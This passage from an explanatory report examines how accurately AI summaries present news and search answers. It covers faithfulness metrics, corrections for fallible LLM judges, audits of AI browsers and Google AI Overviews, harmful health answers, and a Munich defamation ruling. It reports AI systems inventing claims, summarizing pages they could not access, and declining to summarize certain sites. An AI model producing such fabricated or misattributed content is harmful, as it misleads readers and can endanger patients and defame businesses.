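The result depends heavily on the questions. The software might generate the question "Which pool did the council vote on?" from the reversed summary. The answer from both texts would be the Mill Lane pool, so this question would not reveal the reversal. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 for their version of the method. One of their models had written that a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The software generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article, and passed the summary.

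All of these measures also reward copying. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) compared summarization models and found that models that took more of their wording from the source got higher faithfulness scores. A model can therefore improve its score by pasting in sentences, without getting better at condensing. This isn't entirely a flaw, because copying does prevent many errors, but it makes scores hard to compare between a product that quotes and one that rewrites.

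### One claim at a time

The approach that most researchers now use comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits a text into atomic claims and looks for each of them in a chosen source:

> score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the text

Min and colleagues tested claim-by-claim checking on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Human checkers, at a cost of about $4 per biography, found support for 58% of the claims by the ChatGPT of the time and 71% of those by Perplexity, which could search the web. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. When a language model did the checking instead, its scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. It could still have misjudged many individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions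 cancel out in the average.

Min and colleagues state openly that the formula makes three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies mostly meet these conditions, but news summaries often don't. The reversed Aldbrook summary scores 67% even though it gets the one important fact backwards, because every claim counts equally. If an AI Overview has eight sources, two of them may well disagree, as happened with the date of *Good Grief*.

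### How well the best checkers agree with people

A language model that decides whether a claim is correct or supported is called a model judge. The main public test for judges that compare a claim with a text is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a human label. Its measure is balanced accuracy:

> balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

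A judge that accepts every claim scores 50%. Plain accuracy would give it a misleading 92% on the largest of the eleven datasets, because 92% of the claims there are supported.

In November 2026 the best published system on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the same score for their system, which combines three models. They sell the system but have released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. The next four systems were within a point of the leader. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives one of them, Jev, 78.6%, almost the same as its leaderboard score.

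Checkers with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones, while one of its component models, used alone, accepts 89% and catches 67%. A publisher that wants to catch as many errors as possible would prefer GauntletScore, but an editor tired of false alarms might prefer the component model.

The checkers do much worse on full news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are close to what browsers and publishers produce. The six best published systems score between 64% and 68% on these. GauntletScore reaches 76%, mainly because it checks the summary sentence by sentence, but it still caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Those it caught but a component model missed typically had one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. These percentages are imprecise because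 there were so few examples.

Some of the disagreement between software judges and people comes from errors by the people. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that people apply this rule inconsistently and often accept a summary that is mostly right. They used five language models to score summaries sentence by sentence in four datasets. In two of the datasets, the human labels matched a summary's average sentence score better than its lowest sentence score with all five models. The evidence from the other two was mixed.

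The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A human reviewer agreed with the models on 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. The check was small and covered only cases where the models were unanimous, but it means that a model can be marked wrong for catching an error the original labellers missed. A score of 80% may therefore somewhat understate a model's accuracy, and a model could score 100% only by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

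### The audit of AI browsers

The largest check of news summaries in real products covers the summary features of the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected political articles that 15 US outlets published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in each browser, requested a summary in the standard way and saved the result, producing 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

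OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own and compared them with the article. It labelled a sentence supported only if the article supported every fact in it. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 2.5% contradicted the article, and 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. The share of supported sentences was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome.

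The researchers examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found 163 that the source article did not fully support.

| Type of error | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Statement credited to the wrong person or group | 51 |
| Implied meaning overstated | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 |
| Accurate background that the article lacks | 19 |
| Material from elsewhere on the web page | 19 |
| Invented claim | 9 |
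| Correction of a mistake in the article | 1 |

Attribution errors typically arose when a model combined statements from two speakers. One article quoted a rights advocate who expected about 200 immigration agents to begin raids in Chicago before dawn, while local officials had confirmed only a general expectation of raids in several cities. The summary credited the details to "rights advocates and local officials". A reader would think the city government had confirmed a number that came from one advocate.

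Xia and colleagues make a reasonable case that the summaries are "broadly accurate". About 1% of sentences contained invented claims. Many of the other errors were slips few readers would care about, such as "Russian-speaking minorities" for "Russian minorities", and some of the unsupported material was true. The results also hardly varied with the outlet's politics. Edge scored 88.5% on left-leaning outlets and 88.0% on right-leaning ones. The averages for the 19 topics were all within about five points of each other.

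The case is weaker for anyone who reads whole summaries, because the nine invented claims were in nine different summaries, one in ten of the total. According to one of them, Donald Trump had declined to give a start date for the raids "due to security concerns", a reason that is not in the article. With only 90 summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and the uncertainty is even larger because the summaries came from just 30 articles.

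The researchers also rank attribution errors as less serious than inaccurate wording. That seems right when a summary turns one advocate into several, but wrong when it attributes "a panic over nothing" to the engineer who found the cracks. For the BBC, a misattribution is among the worst errors a summary can contain.

The audit probably makes Chrome look a little better than it is. When a website blocked a page until visitors proved they were human, Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary of the page anyway. The researchers removed more than 600 Chrome summaries of pages with such a challenge on the screen. This was sensible, since automated collection triggers these challenges far more often than ordinary reading does. But summarizing an article the model had no access to is about as serious as a summary failure can be. The researchers also left out two right-wing sites, Breitbart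 and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarize them.

### Why error rates differ between studies

Xia and colleagues present their result as a correction to the more negative findings from the BBC and the EBU, but the tasks differed. A browser already has the right article, while the assistants in the broadcasters' tests had to find sources and combine them. The scoring also differed, because the journalists judged whole answers and GPT-5.5 judged individual sentences.

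An error rate can vary widely depending on whether it counts claims, sentences or whole summaries. For example, a service might produce summaries of five sentences, with four claims per sentence and errors that occur independently. If the sources support 95.4% of its claims, they fully support 0.954⁴ = 82.8% of its sentences and 0.828⁵ = 39% of its summaries. The service could truthfully report an error rate of 5% by claim, 17% by sentence or 61% by summary.

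| Unit | What counts as a success | Imaginary service | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The source supports the claim | 95% | 67% for AI Overviews (Oumi) |
| Sentence | The source supports every claim in the sentence | 83% | 82.8% for AI browsers (Xia and colleagues) |
| Summary | The source supports every sentence | 39% | 12% for Chrome, 25% for Edge, 42% for Comet (Xia and colleagues) |
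| Question | The text contains the right answer to the question | Depends on the question | 91% for AI Overviews (Oumi) |

The figures for AI Overviews come from Oumi, a company that builds tools for checking AI text, and show how much results from one dataset can differ depending on the unit counted. Counting by question ignores everything in the summary except the answer. This suits someone who only wants the year of a treaty, but it is useless for a news summary shown to readers who haven't asked a question.

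Errors in real summaries seem to cluster, so that some summaries have several and others none. In the browser audit, an average of 26.5% of summaries across the three browsers had every sentence supported. The hand-checked summaries had nearly ten sentences each, and if errors were independent, only about 16% of summaries of that length would be free of them. Variation in length would also raise the share of error-free summaries.

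Length probably also explains why, in the audit, Edge had the highest share of supported sentences but Comet had far more summaries with no unsupported sentences. If errors were independent, Edge's two figures would fit summaries of about eleven sentences, and Comet's would fit summaries of about five. A reader who wants a summary without errors might therefore do better with Comet, despite its lower accuracy per sentence, because there is less text to get wrong, but that reader would also learn less.

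Studies also disagree about what counts as an error. Xia and colleagues checked 880 sentences by hand, and the error rate among them depends on the definition. It is 18.5% if everything the article does not fully support counts as an error, and 14% if accurate background, material from elsewhere on the page and the one correction are excluded. It is 3% if only contradictions and inventions count, and 1% if only inventions do. The broadcasters' journalists asked whether a fault could materially mislead, which is stricter than asking whether a fact was invented but more lenient than asking whether the article supports every word.

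The browser audit and the EBU's test therefore do not clearly contradict each other. The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. In the browser audit, roughly three-quarters of summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support, but most of those sentences would not have met the EBU's definition of "significant". Nobody has applied both standards to the same summaries, which would be the obvious way to find out how much better browsers are.

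### Correcting for a fallible judge

A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses errors and it raises false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it catches, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it leaves alone. The error rate that it reports combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

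Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 11% of claims, and earlier tests put its sensitivity at 90% and its specificity at 95%. The true error rate is then (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.85, or about 7%. At that rate, 70 of every 1,000 claims are wrong, and the judge catches 63 of them. It also flags 5% of the 930 correct claims, which is about 47. That makes 110 flags, over 40% of which are false alarms.

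Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on how common errors are. With the judge in this example, the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below one in three, because correct claims then outnumber wrong ones by enough that the judge raises more false alarms than it misses errors. The raw figure will therefore usually overstate the error rate of a service that makes few errors.

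The effect is larger with a weaker judge. If 5% of a service's claims were unsupported, a judge with GauntletScore's average sensitivity and specificity on LLM-AggreFact would flag about 21% of them. LLM-AggreFact's material is deliberately varied and sometimes very hard, so a judge might do better on ordinary news. Still, a headline that reports a judge's raw output as the error rate could overstate the true rate by a factor of four.

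The correction requires people to label some claims by hand. If the 90% and 95% in the example were measured on 100 wrong claims and 100 correct ones, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 11%, even if the judge had checked millions of claims. Labeling more claims by hand would narrow that range.

Very low error rates are even harder to measure. If the judge with 95% specificity flagged only 4% of claims, the formula would give a true rate of −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, had the same problem. Its judge had a specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. A judge with that specificity could not detect a true error rate of one in a thousand.

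The formula also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on everything it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. He recommends reporting the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one subject, a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

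Hobbs and Hinson quote figures from Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries stray from a given text. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Newer models may be less faithful, perhaps because they draw more inferences from what they read. The same pattern would also appear if the checking software made more mistakes with their style of writing.

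Xia and colleagues did not apply a correction, but one would probably have made little difference. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on 94% of the sampled sentences, which is a good result but less impressive given that a judge that accepted every sentence would have agreed on 81%. More reassuringly, people found 18.5% of the sampled sentences unsupported, close to the 17.2% GPT-5.5 found in the full collection. Two human annotators agreed on only 87% of a smaller set before resolving their differences, so the border between supported and unsupported is itself uncertain. The researchers give no separate figures for each browser, and some of the gap between Edge and Chrome could come from the judge, though surely not all twelve points.

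### What a faithfulness score leaves out

Methods that check only the claims in a summary miss omissions, as the Aldbrook item showed. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, the share of the summary's claims that are correct, and not recall, the share of the necessary information that the summary includes. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. A summary consisting only of "The Mill Lane pool is in Aldbrook" would get a perfect score.

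Software could also run the check in reverse, by listing the article's main facts and looking for each one in the summary. Somebody would first have to decide which facts are the main ones. A summary has to drop nearly everything, so an omission is only a fault if it changes what the reader understands. "The Mill Lane pool will reopen in March" is at fault for leaving out the condition, but not for leaving out the name of the councillor who opposed the closure. Deciding which omissions matter takes judgement about the whole story, which is much harder than looking up a figure.

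A summary can change an article's emphasis even when every sentence in the summary is true. Xia and colleagues describe an article that first reported that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with the outbreak, and the model that rated emotions scored them higher for fear than the article. In other cases, a summary kept the criticism from a long article but dropped the context that had softened it.

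Summaries more often made the tone calmer or more neutral. Among articles that expressed anger, 56% got a calmer summary, and about a third of articles with a political slant got a more neutral one. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet toned down both sides at about the same rate. A model, GPT-5.2, also made these ratings. It agreed with a human annotator on anger in only 80% of a small sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

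Xia and colleagues mostly count these shifts as improvements, and they may be for readers who want to know what happened. But a tool that makes partisan articles sound neutral can also distort them, even if readers are happier with the result. If a columnist is furious about the closure of a pool and wants readers to know it, a summary saying that the columnist "raises concerns" misrepresents the column, although every claim in the summary is supported.

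A faithfulness check also accepts mistakes copied from the source and penalises a summary that corrects them. In the browser audit, an article about a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, gave the title of a chapter as the title of the book. One summary gave the correct title, and the audit had to count that sentence as an error.

### Checking a summary before anyone sees it

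A company could use a judge model to check every summary against its source before showing it, since it already has both texts. An audit published months later doesn't help the person who read the false summary.

Cost used to be the main objection to automatic checking. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimated, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, that checking a response could cost more than ten times as much as writing it, because the checker has to run once for every sentence. Small specialised models could already do the benchmark's checks for about $1 instead of $100, and several of the models now leading the benchmark are also fairly small. Hobbs and Hinson save money by sending a claim to their slow, expensive model only when two cheap ones do not confidently agree that it is supported. The cheap models settled only 20% of the claims, but they were correct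 on 98.7% of those. Checking still takes time, and a search engine designed to answer within a second or two has little time for it.

The benefit of checking depends on what happens to the summaries that fail. On full news articles, GauntletScore accepted 95% of the supported summaries and caught 58% of the unsupported ones. If 100 of every 1,000 summaries contained something unsupported, and every summary that failed was blocked, the check would stop 58 faulty summaries and 45 good ones. Readers would see 897 summaries, 42 of them faulty, so the error rate would fall from 10% to just under 5%. The remaining errors would be the hardest for both readers and software to spot.

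Repairing flawed summaries instead of discarding them keeps more of the good ones but brings new risks. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) describe a system they built. It extracts up to ten claims from a summary, uses two models from different companies to look for contradictions, and rewrites only the claims that fail. They report that it made summaries more consistent with the facts while preserving most of their content. They keep the edits small because a freer rewrite could change the story's emphasis or framing.

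One system compares claims with Wikipedia and the open web as well as with the source. This can catch a newspaper's mistake, but it mixes faithfulness to the source with factual accuracy. If an article reports a new fact that is not yet on other pages, the system might change a faithful summary to match outdated information. For breaking news, the source alone is probably the better standard, at least when the summary carries the publisher's name.

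Deleting a suspicious claim is simpler and can do more damage. If a judge wrongly flagged "if the council can find the £600,000" and the software cut it, the summary would state that the pool will reopen in March. The check would have made a faithful summary misleading. A second check would pass the new version or, at best, reject a sentence that was correct before the cut.

Checking summaries before display suits some products much better than others. Apple's notification summaries condense alerts of about a sentence, and Hobbs and Hinson found that their system did better with sources under 200 words than with ones over 800. A judge model that compared "Netanyahu arrested" with an alert about an arrest warrant would have had a good chance of catching the error, although running a second model on a phone uses power. A false alarm would have done very little harm, because the phone could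 have shown the publisher's original alerts.

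## How accurate Google's AI Overviews are

Outsiders can check AI Overviews only after Google shows them, so they collect and test them in bulk. Oumi did this for the New York Times and found that 91% of Overviews answered the question correctly, but the cited sources supported only 67% of their claims. Xu and colleagues put the share of supported claims at 89%. Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what each group searched for and how much of each source it read.

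### The New York Times test

The newspaper published Oumi's results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi entered the questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 for the most complex questions.

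Oumi's software opened each search in a browser disguised as an ordinary user's, expanded the Overview and took a screenshot, which a model converted to text. The software then downloaded the cited pages and looked for the exact passage each link pointed to. GPT-5 compared the Overview's answer with the one in SimpleQA, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

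Between the two rounds, the share of Overviews with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the cited passages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

The Overviews made several kinds of error. One gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages this Overview cited, one did not mention the opening, one was vague about it, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. Another Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall's list of inductees, where a reader could have seen his name.

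The New York Times also found a Google user who caught an error without clicking anything. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the answer in the Overview was that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death appeared directly below it. Punwasi had searched because a news story implied Hogan was dead, so he already had a reason to doubt the answer.

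### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in SimpleQA could have inflated the 9% error rate. If 3% of its answers were wrong and the Overviews got all of those questions right, the true rate would be 6%. The wrong answers would affect the measured improvement much less, since Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

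Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by at most about three percentage points between the original test and the version Google prefers, a fact-checked set that Google made from about a quarter of the questions. This answers the first objection fairly well but not the second. People ask Google many questions that are easier than SimpleQA's, so Overviews probably get fewer than 9% of ordinary factual questions wrong. But the 9% doesn't include false details around the answer.

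In Google's own published tests, the underlying model, Gemini 3, gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone. Google said that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first. Oumi's 9% error rate fits that explanation, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

The figures for support have a different weakness, which is that Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links highlighted. It also left out Overviews with links that did not lead to a passage it could find. Suppose a link to the Aldbrook article highlighted only its first sentence, about the council's vote. The claim that repairs will cost £600,000 would then count as unsupported, even though the article gives that figure three sentences later. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may use text outside the highlighted passages. If Google changed how it chooses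 those passages between October and February, the share of unsupported answers could have risen even if the full pages supported the answers just as well as before.

### The audit of trending searches

Each day, Xu and colleagues took the trending searches from Google Trends and entered them in a browser with no history, from a single location in the United States. They then used Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, to split the Overviews into atomic claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. This gave 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews.

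| What the model found in the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Sources that disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A contradiction | 2.7% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. For about 4.1% of claims, at least one cited page contradicted the Overview. The other 7.0% may or may not be true.

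The researchers checked both stages by hand. Grok had extracted 1,379 claims from 100 Overviews, and only 24 were faulty, half of them because they made no sense on their own. It had also missed 273 facts, so roughly one fact in six never reached the second stage. To check that stage, two annotators reviewed 100 verdicts, 20 for each row of the table. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "unsupported" and 38 of the 40 verdicts of "supported". In the other two, Grok had overstated the support.

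This is good evidence that the claims Grok flagged lacked support in the text it had. It is weaker evidence about the unsupported claims Grok missed, because 40 verdicts represented the 87,204 claims it rated as supported. If one in 20 of those claims was actually unsupported, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%.

### What missing page text does to the estimate

The share of claims marked as unsupported may be too high, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of all references. If an Overview took a claim from a Facebook post, Grok could not find it and marked it as unsupported. About 60% of the claims marked as contradicted or unmentioned were in Overviews that cited at least one such site. Xu and colleagues calculate that the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if the missing posts supported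 all of those claims.

That lower limit is probably too low, even by the researchers' own rules. A claim that a Facebook post supports but another cited page contradicts has conflicting sources, which also counts as a failure. If the missing posts supported only the claims that no page mentioned, the figure would be about 6.7%. Even that assumes all of those claims came from social media, which is very unlikely.

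Cited pages can also change before researchers capture them. For weather searches, Google takes the temperature from a live feed, but the researchers sometimes captured the cited page hours or days later, when it showed a different number. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, counted as supported. But climate made up under 2% of the Overviews, so removing it would lower the overall share of unsupported claims by less than a percentage point if those Overviews were of average length.

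11.0% is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for trending searches, but the true value could plausibly be between about 7% and 15%.

### Why 33% and 11% are closer than they look

Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts that few pages cover, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which usually concern something that many news sites have just reported. Xu and colleagues also gave their judge whole pages instead of highlighted passages.

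The judges probably differ as well. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used an older, public version of Oumi's judge and compared its verdicts on 100 statements with their own. They disagreed with it on 19, and for 16 of those they found support that the judge had missed. The newer HallOumi++ may be less strict. Oumi's own hand checks found few mistakes, but the checks were small, and one covered just 25 Overviews.

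The two audits produced similar results for whole Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the sources supported every claim in 41.9% of them, and Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported. The similarity is partly coincidence, since the questions and methods were so different. But in both collections, most Overviews contained at least one claim that the judge could not find in the sources. In the trending searches, such claims were usually a small part of the text. The median Overview had support for 93% of its claims, and fewer than 3% of Overviews had support for less than half.

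### Better sources, same faithfulness

Xu and colleagues found that how well an Overview's claims were supported was largely independent of how credible its sources were. They scored sites from 0 to 1 with an index built from several ratings of news sites, in which Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page, so Google seems to pick its sources with some care. A different index, based on which news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference. Sports Overviews cited slightly more credible sites than health Overviews did, but support for their claims was only about average, while health had the highest support of any category.

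A credible source is more likely to be right, but a model can misread Reuters as easily as it misreads a blog. It can also accurately repeat a false claim from a worthless source. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his win.

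Choosing better sources should therefore make Overviews more accurate, but it won't do much about claims that the sources don't contain. To reduce those, Google would have to change how the model writes the text or check the text afterwards.

### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

The most repeated number from the New York Times article is its estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The newspaper applied the 9 percent error rate Oumi found to Google's more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. That gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search shows an Overview.

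*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) puts the number of false summaries at up to 225 billion a year. That is 4.5% of five trillion searches, so whoever calculated it must have assumed that about half of all searches show an Overview. Xu and colleagues found that a much smaller share of the trending searches showed one.

| Share of searches that show an Overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
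|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million |
| 50% (implied by Chandler's total) | 26 million |
| 13.7% (trending searches) | 7 million |

These are all estimates, not measurements. The 9% comes from difficult questions written for a test, and nobody has shown that it applies to ordinary searches. Many searches have no single right answer, and some aren't questions at all, such as typing a shop's name to reach its website. The 13.7% comes from trending searches, which are a poor guide to searches in general. Seven million is therefore no better supported than 51 million, even if it sounds more cautious.

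The total also depends on what counts as an error. With the same 13.7%, Google would show about 78 million Overviews an hour. Overviews in the trending-search audit contained an average of 13 claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. At that rate, Google would show over 100 million unsupported claims an hour. A journalist could defend using either that figure or the seven million.

Measuring accuracy properly would require a random sample of the searches people make, together with the Overviews they saw. Only Google has this information. Still, the calculations show that the number of wrong answers is large under any plausible assumption. Even if only 5% of searches showed an Overview and only 1% of those were wrong, Google would give nearly 300,000 wrong answers an hour.

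### The Guardian's investigation of health answers

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews about health. The investigation followed concerns from health groups, charities and professionals, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*. One Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to stay away from fatty food. Doctors normally tell these patients the reverse, and specialists warned that following the Overview could make them more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

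A patient would have had little reason to question that Overview, because avoiding fatty food sounds like ordinary dietary advice. The people who recognised the danger already knew what patients with this cancer should eat.

In another case, an Overview gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without the necessary context, such as age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The Overview left out a qualification, like the missing condition on the reopening of the Mill Lane pool. Readers could compare their results with a range that did not apply to them and wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

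By 11 January, Google had stopped showing Overviews for two searches. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) identifies them as questions about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". When Gizmodo tried both searches two days later, neither produced an Overview. Google had not removed Overviews from health searches in general. Slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

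Google can quickly remove the Overview for one wording of a question, but people can ask the same question in many other ways. It is also hard to check whether a particular error has gone, because the text often changes. When Xu and colleagues collected Overviews for the same search on different days, the two texts were identical in only 0.06% of cases.

Google declined to discuss individual removals. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, a team of clinicians reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate". Google and the Guardian could both be right about the liver tests, since a range can be correct for some people and mislead others, but it is much harder to see how both could be right about the pancreatic cancer advice.

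The Guardian's investigation found serious errors but couldn't measure how often they occur, because it followed up problems instead of drawing a random sample. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that nobody outside the companies can measure the harm, because no outside record of it exists and users have no way to report it. The claim about reporting is a little too strong, since readers can send Google feedback on an Overview, though they can't see what happens to it. The OECD does list the Guardian's findings in its public monitor of AI incidents, in an AI-generated summary titled *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026).

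### An audit of 3,611 health questions

Health Overviews did well in the audit of trending searches, where the cited pages supported 94.8% of their claims, but the audit included only 74 of them. Agnoli and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's published set of realistic health conversations. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and, often, what it should not.

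Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. After correcting for the judge's strictness, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, give or take about 12 percentage points. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims without a citation. About 9% of the Overviews cited nothing, and this was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

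The two results for health differ partly because HealthBench questions are long, averaging 44 words, and often describe a complicated case. Xu and colleagues also told Grok to skip advice and recommendations when extracting claims. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake that none of the cited pages gave. Xu and colleagues probably would not have checked that advice in their audit of trending searches, although advice is the part of a health answer people are most likely to act on.

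GPT-4.1 then graded the Overviews against the physicians' lists, giving them 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. The completeness score was low partly because the physicians had written their lists for somewhat longer answers. When a question called for urgent care, 95% of the Overviews appropriately referred the person to it.

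For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and the AI Overview contained such a claim for 22.2% of them. One Overview recommended checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% rate does not apply to all health searches, because it covers only questions for which physicians expected a particular mistake. GPT-4.1 judged whether the Overviews contained these claims. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but its false positives would raise the figure.

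Overviews whose statements matched their cited pages were no more accurate, judged against the physicians' lists, than those whose statements did not, and Overviews without citations scored about the same as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for matching pages. Either would also explain how Oumi could find more correct answers but less support for them. Links beside a health answer are therefore no sign that the answer is right.

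### After the change to Gemini 4

Google has changed the model again since all three audits. In *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, Southern (2026) reports that Google now also uses this model for the hardest AI Overview questions. In *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Stein (2026) announced the change on 12 November and promised more helpful and intuitive responses.

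The new model may well answer more questions correctly, as Gemini 3 did. It is harder to predict whether its links will support the answers any better, because the last upgrade seems to have made that support worse. Agnoli and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could put the same 3,611 questions to the new version and compare the results.

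## Publisher complaints and court rulings against Google

Publishers have three complaints about Google's AI summaries. Some summaries contain false statements about a publisher or attribute to it something it never reported. The summaries also reduce visits to publishers' sites, and therefore their income. Finally, publishers say that until June 2026 they could not keep their articles out of the summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results.

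Of the three complaints, only the one about false statements concerns distortion. The complaints about lost visits and the lack of choice would remain if every AI Overview were perfect, and the loss of visits might even get worse, because readers would have less reason to open the source. People often conflate the three. Ponsford, for example, accuses AI companies of stealing publishers' traffic in an article about the EBU's test, which measured the quality of answers, not the number of visits. The distinction matters because complaints about false statements have mostly gone to the courts under defamation law, while those about lost visits and the lack of choice have mostly gone to competition authorities.

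### The Munich case

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two publishers, a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a search on 20 January for the company's name together with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. The same search six days later produced a similar text.

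Between them, the two Overviews contained claims that the publishers tricked customers into paid subscriptions, billed them after phone calls that never took place, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to make themselves hard to trace. The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the claimants.

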